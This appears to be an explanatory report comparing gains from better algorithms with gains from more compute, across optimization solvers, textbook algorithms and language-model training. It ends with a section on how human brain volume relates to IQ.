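The first result lies within Grace's range and the second somewhat above it. Koch warned that the figures vary greatly between problems and understate the progress in algorithms, since solvers now finish many problems in seconds that the old programs could not solve in any reasonable time. The average leaves out these problems because it is impossible to calculate a speed-up when one program never finishes.

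Bixby's figures for mixed integer programming are much higher. On 1,852 real problems, CPLEX became almost 30,000 times faster between 1991 and 2007 on the same hardware. Gurobi's solver, which started at about the same level as the last of those CPLEX versions, became another 38.6 times faster from 2009 to 2015, nearly as large a gain in six years as Koch's team found in two decades. Bixby concluded that a 1991 computer with current software would be about 400 times faster than a current computer with 1991 software.

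*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observes that he had a commercial reason to emphasize progress. However, his time limit probably made older solvers look better than they were. Different test problems must explain some of the gap between the two sets of figures. Other estimates vary just as widely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites combined gains from algorithms and hardware of a thousand to a million times since the early 2000s, and Mittelmann, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, puts the historic speed-up at a trillion times.

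### Algorithms from the textbooks

Optimization solvers attracted attention partly because they improved so quickly. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this selection bias by taking their problems from 57 textbooks. They used these textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each for a single problem. They calculated how the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case grows with problem size, rather than timing programs.

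One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the original 1977 method took about n³ steps, and by 1982 researchers had reduced this to about n. For a list of a million numbers, the newer method takes about a trillionth as many steps.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
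|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only on problems with more than about a trillion items. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. But 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, usually because a new algorithm replaced one whose number of steps grew exponentially. When n is 100, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes a million. One that needs 2^n steps takes about 10^30, which is far too many for any computer, so adding hardware could not have produced the same improvement.

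Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, rare jumps, whereas Grace found fairly smooth progress. Both can be right, because Grace's data mostly describe whole programs tested on many problems, and a jump on one problem has little effect on the average of many.

Counting steps can be misleading when each step has a large fixed overhead. A 1990 matrix multiplication method needs fewer steps in theory, but its overhead is so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of nobody who had implemented it. They checked the 65 percent of algorithm families for which they could reconstruct this overhead and found no general tendency for it to rise.

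Their choice of algorithms is a bigger problem for anyone interested in AI. They included only exact methods that guarantee a correct answer, which ruled out neural networks and chess engines. They also recorded no effective improvement when one exponential algorithm replaced another. Under that rule, much of the practical progress in SAT solving would not count, since modern solvers still take exponential time in the worst case.

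### Why the two rates might be linked

The economist Robin Hanson saw Grace's findings before she published them and was puzzled that the two rates were well within a factor of two of each other. Huge companies develop chips through closely coordinated projects, while small groups who watch and copy one another produce most algorithms. He saw no obvious reason for such different processes to advance at about the same speed.

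Hanson's favoured explanation was that better hardware leads to better algorithms. Researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better methods but lack the computing power to test them, so each generation of machines lets them find more that work. He later added that they may already know of a better algorithm whose fixed overhead makes it useless on small machines. Faster computers also lead people to attempt larger problems, on which existing algorithmic improvements help more.

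The history of image recognition offers some support. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of about 15 percent in a major competition, compared with 25 percent for everyone else. In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that the team had used his old type of network with a few tricks. He credited their success to a very efficient implementation on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once, which let them train a model in about a week and try many variations. The SAT experiment also fits, since new solvers gained much more from a new computer than old solvers did.

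Hanson predicted from his explanation that algorithms that work through their steps one at a time would improve more slowly, while parallel algorithms, which divide work among many processors, would keep up their pace. His reason was that the speed of single processors was by then rising more slowly, while parallel computing was still advancing quickly. Linear programming roughly fits this prediction, since it progressed little in the decade after 2004 and has gained more recently from GPUs. Mixed integer programming fits less well, because Gurobi reported rapid gains between 2009 and 2015, although some of them may have come from using several processor cores at once.

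The coincidence may also be weaker than Hanson thought. Some of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families did not improve at all, while others improved far more than hardware did, so an average close to the hardware rate could depend on which problems researchers chose to study.

If faster hardware does lead to better algorithms, experiments that keep the program fixed measure only the immediate gain from more computing power, and a slowdown in hardware progress would eventually slow progress in algorithms too.

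## Better algorithms against more compute in machine learning

Comparing old and new methods is harder in machine learning than for sorting programs or solvers. Researchers must train a neural network before they can judge it, and training a very large one with the methods of 2012 would be very expensive and produce a model nobody would want. Most estimates therefore come from records of models that companies and universities trained for other reasons. Only a few come from experiments, which used small models.

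### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers usually describe a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 20, the gain is 5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. Most earlier work used a single number for every C, which assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally.

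Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses four times as much compute as before and a method three times as efficient, effective compute rises 12-fold, and the new model should perform as well as the old method would have with 12 times the original compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) illustrates this with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left. If the new line is also steeper, the distance between the lines grows with compute, so no single number describes the gain.

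### Early estimates for images and text

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 public image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the network with which Geoffrey Hinton's team won the 2012 ImageNet competition. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen 44-fold. It had halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

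Epoch AI summarizes a later analysis by Erdil and Besiroglu, who fitted a formula based on scaling laws to data on a hundred image models. They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a gain of 2.5 times a year, with an interval of 1.4 to 8. They credited about 45 percent of progress to more compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data.

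Erdil and Besiroglu also found that the earlier method has a weakness because its answer depends on the target. An early network can reach an easy target with more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. It might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress. They calculated that the choice of target could change the estimated rate by about a factor of ten.

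The best-known estimate for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year and 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Physical compute grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period, so algorithms contributed 14 doublings and hardware 23. The two algorithm figures are slightly inconsistent, because a gain of 2.8 times a year reaches 22,000 in less than ten years. Over all eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain averages about 2.5 times a year.

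### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach's team looked for the causes of the 22,000-fold gain using ablations, experiments in which researchers swap one part of a model for an older or simpler version and measure how much more compute the model then needs.

The starting point was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size summary of what it has read. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all current language models use it. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and calculates how relevant each one is to the next prediction. It can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once.

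Developers have changed many details of the transformer since then. Gundlach's team tested the functions that neurons apply to their inputs, how the network represents word order, and normalization, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range. They also tested the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) and the schedule that sets how large the adjustments are. Changes to normalization and the optimizer helped most, though each by less than a factor of two, and the common schedules hardly differed in their effect.

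Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a total of 21.7 times, but when the researchers made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9 times. Improvements can overlap, presumably because several of them fix the same problem, so multiplying results from separate papers will tend to overestimate progress.

Three other sources of progress were hard to test at this scale, so the team took figures from the literature. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, gave a gain of about 2 times. Better data gave up to 3 times and better tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) about 1.6 times, though the team considered both figures highly uncertain. Including all three brings the total gain to about 76 times, still a factor of 290 below 22,000.

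Some of the changes also have benefits that this measure misses. Newer normalization methods make training less likely to fail, and a technique called FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. But these benefits can't explain the missing factor, because the 22,000 figure also measures FLOP.

### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach's team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the compute gap between them widened at lower loss. The loss in their experiments has an irreducible part of about 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring the excess above that down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

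The two types of network follow power laws with different exponents. In the team's fits, excess loss falls as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and as C^−0.093 for the transformer. If C₁ is the compute the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C₂, setting the two losses equal gives

C₁ ∝ C₂^(0.093/0.067) = C₂^1.39

The gain is C₁/C₂, so it grows as C₂^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its lead by about 2.4.

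Because of this difference, halving the excess loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with the LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with the transformer. Both factors are much larger than the 90 from Hoffmann's exponents, which came from different data and a different tokenizer, but the two networks were compared using the same data and tokenizer. The transformer provided a head start and also made every later increase in hardware more useful.

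Most of the other changes had no such effect. A "retro" transformer with four of the newer details reversed had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. Switching optimizers also barely changed the exponent. These improvements are worth about the same factor at every size.

The second gain that depends on scale came from replacing Kaplan's advice on dividing compute, which favoured larger models over more text, with Hoffmann's. Gundlach's team assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. At 10^19 FLOP, the two are almost equally efficient. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, Hoffmann's is 3.7 times more efficient, and at 10^24 FLOP it is about 18 times more efficient by the same calculation. These estimates assume that developers followed Kaplan and then Hoffmann,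 but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

Extending all these results to the compute of 2023 gives the following reconstruction, measured against the LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with compute divided as Kaplan advised | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
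| Changes worth the same at every size | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 11.7 | 100% |

The two changes whose value grows with scale account for 88 percent of the doublings. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach's team suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

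The experiments were tiny. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. According to Epoch AI, which examined an earlier version of the paper, the largest LSTM used less than 10^17 FLOP. The reconstruction for 2023 therefore extends the LSTM's curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute.

Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the gain. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, while keeping the curves matched to the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress throughout that range, so the division between causes is more certain than the total.

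The LSTM may also not have had a fair test, because few researchers have studied how to train large LSTMs, while thousands have worked on transformers. Researchers long thought that SGD, an older optimizer, was much worse for transformers than its successor, Adam, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Similar work on LSTMs might reduce the transformer's lead. On the other hand, the team's passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably hid some of the transformer's advantage on longer texts.

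Other evidence on the transformer is reasonably consistent. Gundlach's team estimated the transformer's gain at about 77 times for 2017 training runs, Ho and Besiroglu's team estimated 60 times in 2024, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP. A study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. But several other studies found that changing the network or the optimizer had little effect on exponents, so steeper curves may be rare.

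### Why the credit cannot be divided

When an algorithm's value grows with compute, no single way of dividing progress between algorithms and hardware is correct for every purpose. Suppose a new method is worth 10 times as much compute in a small training run and 1,000 times as much in a run a million times larger. A developer who adopts the method and moves to the larger run increases effective compute, measured by the old method, by a factor of a billion. If the method comes first, it contributes a factor of 10 and the hardware contributes a factor of 100 million. If the hardware comes first, it contributes a factor of a million and the method contributes a factor of 1,000.

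The extra factor of 100 occurs only when both changes are made. Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. In this example, the better algorithm would be credited with two of the nine factors of ten. This division is fair, but the shares cannot be used to predict what either change would have achieved alone.

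Merge sort's advantage over bubble sort likewise grew with the length of the list. Language model developers with large budgets have therefore benefited far more from the same published methods than those with small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have increased effective compute only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold increase they allow for hardware under Moore's law. For the large training runs of 2023, better algorithms increased effective compute by a factor of thousands.

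The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. A company might train a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, keeping the same design but using 4.1 times as much compute each time. Gundlach's team calculate that its algorithms would seem to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against an ordinary transformer, they would show the same twofold gain every year, with no growth. The apparent progress against the LSTM would come from larger training runs making fuller use of the transformer, which was invented in 2017.

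A statement such as "algorithms improve threefold each year" is therefore incomplete without a reference method and an amount of compute. If the reference is an LSTM, the figure might remain high for years after researchers stopped finding better methods.

### Estimates of the current rate

Ho and colleagues used the capability scale behind the ECI to estimate the yearly gain from better algorithms, which they put at 0.297 units. Dividing this by their average Llama slope of 0.168 and exponentiating gives e^(0.297/0.168), so the gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 6 each year. The result depends heavily on the slope. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year, while the lower slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When the team tracked the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

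Epoch AI's best guess for the gain from better algorithms across all training is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Anson Ho, who made the estimate, also led the two earlier ones and warned that his answer might change from one day to the next. In one of his examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Comparing the two on the curve for older GPT models implies a smaller gain, a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

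Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 3.5 a year for the whole of training, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham's team also summarize Gundlach's results as a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. The frontier figure in Gundlach's paper is now 2.1, and its small-scale total, a factor of 76 over eleven years, works out to about 1.5 a year.

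*The Price of Progress*, which Gundlach also led, starts from what users pay to obtain a given benchmark score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes its finding that, among open models and with the fall in hardware prices divided out, algorithmic efficiency improved by around 3 times a year. Prices for users fell faster because hardware also got cheaper. This estimate concerns the cost of running models, which can fall without any change in the cost of training them, so its agreement with the training estimates is weaker support than it seems.

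The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the highest figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, MIRI identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the decline in compute over time. The median line implies that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement implies a factor of about 60. For the following year, the author expected a factor of 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

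| Estimate | Gain per year | Doublings per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5 times | 0.6 | Pre-training, from small experiments and published figures |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | 2.1 times (2.5 in Cunningham's summary) | 1.1 (1.3) | Pre-training, extrapolated to the largest runs |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | 2.8 times | 1.5 | Pre-training, from published models of 2012–2023 |
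| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 1.6 | Cost of running open models, without hardware price falls |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5 times | 1.8 | All training |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times (1 to 50) | 2.6 | Benchmark capability of leading models |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 10 times (2 to 50) | 3.3 | All training, as one researcher's best guess |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 4.0 to 5.9 | Catching up with a capability that already exists |

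Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency. The compute needed for a given capability falls a thousandfold in a little over six years at the low end of that range, and in 20 months at the high end. Barnett points out that a government that limited the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved.

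### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates vary partly because they include different things. Gundlach's work covers pre-training up to 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Gundlach's team cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though those models also cost more to run. An estimate that covers only two or three years will be much higher if it includes this change.

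Matching an existing capability is also easier than reaching it first. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, and took 3 percent of the compute to train. That is a more than 30-fold reduction, not counting the compute used to train BERT. The first developer to reach a capability cannot save compute this way, because no stronger model exists to learn from. MIRI's figures may accurately describe how quickly competitors can imitate the best models but overstate how quickly the compute needed to create the best models falls.

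Better data may also account for some of the apparent progress in algorithms. An improvement of 10 times a year would imply a gain of nearly a million times between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI doubted that algorithms alone could explain such a gain, because the two designs are fairly similar. It cites Beren Millidge's argument that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data, including carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. Gundlach's team found less support for this explanation in older data, since most historical collections of web text were within a factor of 3 of one another in a large comparison. That comparison used general web text, so it doesn't show how much developers have gained from data made for particular tasks.

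Parker Whitfill's objection applies to estimates based on records of past models. The 2024 paper by Ho and Besiroglu's team assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. If developers with better methods use less compute because they need less, models with modest compute budgets will often do surprisingly well. The estimates will then understate the value of compute and overstate how much compute each year's improvement in methods is worth. If the developers with the best methods also have the largest budgets, the estimates will err in the opposite direction.

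Epoch AI reports that, on Whitfill's argument, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. Dividing the logarithm of the yearly gain by nine would reduce a gain of 3 times a year to about 1.13 times. This is an extreme case, and the gpt-oss comparison suggests faster progress. But given Whitfill's objection, a long record of models cannot by itself establish even the approximate size of the gain. Controlled experiments avoid this bias, but they require a long extrapolation, as in Gundlach's work.

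Training for well-known benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, but Anson Ho thought this justified only slightly more doubt, because some of the improvement does carry over to other tasks.

### Algorithms beside the growth of training compute

Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, or 2.0 to 2.3 doublings a year, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, although data since 2024 are scarce. If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and methods improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold, and methods account for about 42 percent of the doublings. Using Gundlach's figure of 2.1-fold for methods would lower that share to 33 percent, and using Epoch AI's figure of 10-fold would raise it to 60 percent.

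Such shares suggest that if training compute stopped growing, progress would continue at perhaps a third to three fifths of its previous rate. Scale-dependent gains make that forecast too optimistic, because part of what the calculation credits to methods came from using them in larger training runs. Cunningham's team illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. While T is below A, better algorithms add nothing, and doubling compute quadruples capability. Once T is above A, doubling either one doubles capability, provided A does not overtake T. If compute is fixed, capability can never exceed T², no matter how good the algorithms become.

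Limited hardware might also prevent researchers from recognizing a good method. The transformer's lead was much smaller in small experiments than in large training runs, and a method could even outperform its rivals at large scale after doing worse than them at small scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who concluded that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

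Cunningham's team consider the evidence for scale-dependent progress conclusive, while Epoch AI is reluctant to rely so heavily on one paper. Epoch's caution about the size of the effect seems right, because the LSTM curve extends so far beyond the measurements. Even if the effect is as large as Gundlach's team estimate, past progress may not show what researchers would do with a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham's team point out that developers expected to have more compute each year, so they had every reason to look for methods that suited large training runs. If they expected no increase, they might look for methods that made better use of the compute they had, as university researchers already do to some extent.

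There are signs that models can improve without much more training compute. Cunningham's team reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year, well above Gundlach's estimate of 1.5 times a year for small training runs. Epoch AI also observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data a more likely cause than methods that depend on scale. Some of that improvement still required hardware, because generating training examples with other models takes compute that isn't counted in the final training run.

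## Brain size and intelligence among humans

Humans are the best-studied general intelligences, and their brains differ in size but share much the same design. Comparing people with larger and smaller brains is therefore about the closest biological equivalent to adding hardware while keeping the algorithms fixed. However, brain size varies only modestly among adults, with a standard deviation of about 10 percent of the average volume.

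### What an IQ score measures

Psychologists measure intelligence with sets of short tests, such as defining words, completing patterns and repeating lists of digits. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. According to Lee and Morris (2025), who reviewed genetic research on intelligence, an IQ score combines the results. If the tests are reliable, the score measures the common factor behind them, known as general intelligence or g.

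Test makers fit the ranking of people's results to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| IQ | Standard deviations from the average | People who score lower |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −2 | 2.3% |
| 85 | −1 | 16% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 115 | +1 | 84% |
| 130 | +2 | 97.7% |
| 145 | +3 | 99.87% |

Because the scale has no true zero, the ratio between two scores depends on these choices. An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70, but if test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of 2.6.

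The IQ scale also extends past any rank that a person could hold. On the bell curve, an IQ of 200 belongs to one person in about 77 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive. A forecast that some system will have an IQ of 200 or 300 therefore gives little information about what the system could do.

### The correlation between volume and test scores

European and Russian researchers began collecting the brains of dead scientists and artists in the 1830s, but learned little from them, according to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*. Others measured people's heads, but head size is only a rough guide to brain size. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) later let researchers measure the volume of living brains. The first MRI study to compare brain volume with IQ, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 20 men and 0.33 among 20 women.

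A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. If someone's brain is one standard deviation larger than average, their expected IQ is r standard deviations above average, or 15r points. With r = 0.24, that is 3.6 points. Brain volume predicts a share r² of the variation in IQ, here about 6 percent. Someone who always guessed that the larger-brained of two people had the higher IQ would be right about 58 percent of the time.

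Later estimates come mostly from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. McDaniel published one in 2005, and Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues published a much larger one in 2015. *Brain volume and intelligence* (Gignac and Bates, 2017) reanalysed part of the 2015 data. The largest meta-analysis so far is *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022).

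Two other estimates use data from UK Biobank, a research project that has scanned the brains of thousands of British adults. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) studied people over 40, nearly all of White European descent. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combines four cognitive tests into one general factor. A review, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, gives that second study's correlation as 0.276.

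| Study | Data | People | Correlation as measured | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel (2005) | 37 samples of healthy people | 1,530 | 0.29 | 0.33, for restricted range |
| Pietschnig's team (2015) | 120 samples, some of patients | 6,778 | 0.24 | – |
| Gignac and Bates | 32 samples of healthy adults | 1,758 | 0.29 | 0.31, for restricted range |
| Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) | 123 samples of healthy people | 23,403 | 0.24 | 0.29, for restricted range |
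| Nave and colleagues | UK Biobank, one short test | 13,608 | 0.19 | 0.25, for unreliable scores |
| UK Biobank general factor | UK Biobank, four tests | 18,426 | – | 0.28, for what the tests share |

The two UK Biobank estimates are not independent, because they come from the same pool of volunteers. Lee and Morris give about 0.25 as the accepted figure.

### What moves the estimate

The 1991 correlation of 0.51 was probably high by chance. The study included only 20 men, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.78. Researchers are more likely to publish a striking correlation than a weak one, so small early studies tend to exaggerate an effect. In the 2015 meta-analysis, the average correlation was 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in results that Pietschnig's team found elsewhere, largely by writing to researchers.

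The gap was smaller in the 2022 data and could have arisen by chance. The average correlation was 0.25 for published results from healthy people and 0.21 for unpublished ones. Pietschnig and colleagues also used statistical methods that detect whether small studies with low correlations are missing and estimate the average with them included. Two of these methods lowered the published correlation to 0.21 and 0.20. Nave's team avoided the problem by preregistering their study. They published their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a method afterwards for its result.

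Restricted range works in the opposite direction. People who volunteer for brain scans often differ less in IQ than the whole population does, and a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample is similar. If the population's standard deviation is u times the sample's, the usual correction is

r_corrected = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

For example, if the IQ scores in a sample have a standard deviation of 12 instead of 15, u is 1.25, and a measured correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.295. Pietschnig's team could make this correction for only 69 of their 123 healthy samples, because the other studies did not report the spread of scores.

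Unreliable tests also lower the correlation. Nave's main measure was a 13-question test with a two-minute limit, and the same people's scores on two attempts correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.19 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.25, an estimate of what the correlation would be with a perfectly repeatable test.

Gignac and Bates thought most researchers had underestimated this problem. They graded assessments by number of tests, range of abilities covered and length. An excellent one had at least nine tests, covered at least three kinds of ability and took at least 40 minutes. The corrected correlation was 0.21 with fair assessments, 0.32 with good ones and 0.39 with excellent ones. They concluded that the true figure was about 0.40.

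Pietschnig's team disputed this. They calculated the correlation for full IQ in as many as 432 defensible ways, varying which samples they included and how they combined them, and never got a result above 0.37. When they applied Gignac and Bates's choices to the newer and larger collection of data, the result was 0.34. Without correction for restricted range, the correlation was 0.31 for excellent tests and 0.19 for good ones, which supports the view that test quality matters. But it was 0.33 for fair tests, though that figure may be unreliable because it comes from only seven samples.

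Part of the disagreement is hard to settle because long tests are expensive to give to thousands of people. The best-tested samples are therefore usually small, and small samples are the most prone to publication bias. A correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain volume and well-measured intelligence in healthy people fits most of the evidence, while 0.40 seems too high.

### Siblings and genes

Brain size and intelligence could be correlated even if a larger brain did not increase intelligence. Well-off families might give their children better food, which enlarges the brain, and better schools, which raise test scores. Ancestry could also produce a correlation if groups within a country differ in both brain size and circumstances. When Nave's team adjusted for the main patterns of genetic ancestry among their volunteers, the correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. It was also 0.19 when they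 adjusted instead for neighbourhood deprivation and place of birth.

Comparing siblings is a stronger test, because siblings usually share their parents' income, their neighbourhood and their ancestry. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) noted in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* that earlier sibling studies, with fewer than 100 people each, had not found that the sibling with the larger brain scored higher. Samples that small can easily miss a correlation this weak. With a larger sample, Lee's team found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, both when they measured brain volume by MRI and when they used head circumference.

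The result also rules out an explanation based on how people choose partners. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large heads, then after some generations genes for the two traits would often occur in the same families, even if neither trait affected the other. Brain size and IQ would then be correlated across families but not among siblings, because each parent passes on a random one of their two copies of each gene. A child who inherits a gene for a larger brain is no more likely than a sibling without it to inherit an unrelated gene for higher IQ elsewhere in the genome.

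Siblings still differ in illnesses, injuries and experiences, any of which could affect both brain size and test scores. Using the brain might also make it grow, in which case intelligence would affect brain size instead of the reverse. To separate these possibilities, researchers compare genetic sites, places in the genome where people carry different variants. If a larger brain raises IQ, variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ. Variants that raise IQ need not enlarge the brain, because they could instead, for example, adjust the connections between neurons.

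According to Lee and Morris, *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) found 24 leading sites for brain volume, and at all 24 the variant associated with a larger brain was also associated with higher IQ. If the directions were unrelated, the odds against this would be about 17 million to one. Among 243 leading sites for IQ, the directions matched at only 151, or 62 percent. That is more than chance would produce, but far from the near-complete match one would expect if higher intelligence itself enlarged the brain.

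Another genetic study, *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, has similar results. It finds that genes for a larger head in infancy are associated with better test scores, but genes for a heavier or longer baby are not. Brain growth therefore seems to matter more than overall body growth.

Lee and Morris think that brain size probably has a causal effect on intelligence, though Lee also led the sibling study. They acknowledge that the pattern among brain-volume sites weakened when larger studies added more sites. They suggest that volume may be a good proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. This matters for the hardware question because enlarging a brain would then help only if it also increased the real cause.

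Most genetic influences on intelligence also seem to have little to do with overall brain size. Nave's team cite a genetic correlation of about 0.3 between brain volume and intelligence. Squaring this gives 0.09, so genes that affect volume account for only about a tenth of the genetic variation in intelligence.

### IQ points per doubling

If the standard deviation of brain volume is 10 percent, and we count each one as multiplying volume by 1.1, seven standard deviations multiply it by 1.95, which is about a doubling. If brain volume and IQ correlate at 0.2, each standard deviation of volume goes with 3 IQ points, or 21 points per doubling. At a correlation of 0.3, each goes with 4.5 points, or about 32 points per doubling.

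The answer is larger if each standard deviation is a fixed amount, equal to 10 percent of the average brain's volume. Doubling that volume then adds ten standard deviations.

| Correlation | IQ points per standard deviation of volume | Per doubling, if equal ratios add equal IQ | For doubling an average brain, if equal amounts add equal IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.0 | 21 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 26 | 38 |
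| 0.30 | 4.5 | 32 | 45 |
| 0.40 | 6.0 | 42 | 60 |

Human data cannot show which version is right, because the two predictions differ by less than half an IQ point for a brain 20 percent larger than average. Counting in ratios is the more cautious choice, and it matches how Elo ratings and benchmark scores rise with compute. On that basis, the evidence suggests roughly 20 to 30 IQ points per doubling of brain size, close to the 20 points that AI Impacts assumed for illustration.

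Nave's results give a check on this. In that study, an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume, including the fluid in the brain, was associated with a test score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or 2.1 IQ points. If the average volume was around 1,500 cubic centimetres, a doubling would correspond to about 22 points if scores rise with the logarithm of volume, or 32 if they rise linearly with volume. Neither figure is corrected for the test's unreliability.

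A doubling of brain volume corresponds to 20 to 30 IQ points, yet volume predicts only 6 percent of the variation in IQ, partly because it varies little among people. If the computers in an office differed in speed by only about 10 percent but ran programs of very different quality, speed would explain almost none of the variation in how quickly they finished their work. Doubling the speed of any one of them would still halve its time. The share of variation that volume explains is therefore a poor guide to what a much larger brain could do. The number of points per doubling is a better guide, provided that the trend continues beyond the sizes of human brains.

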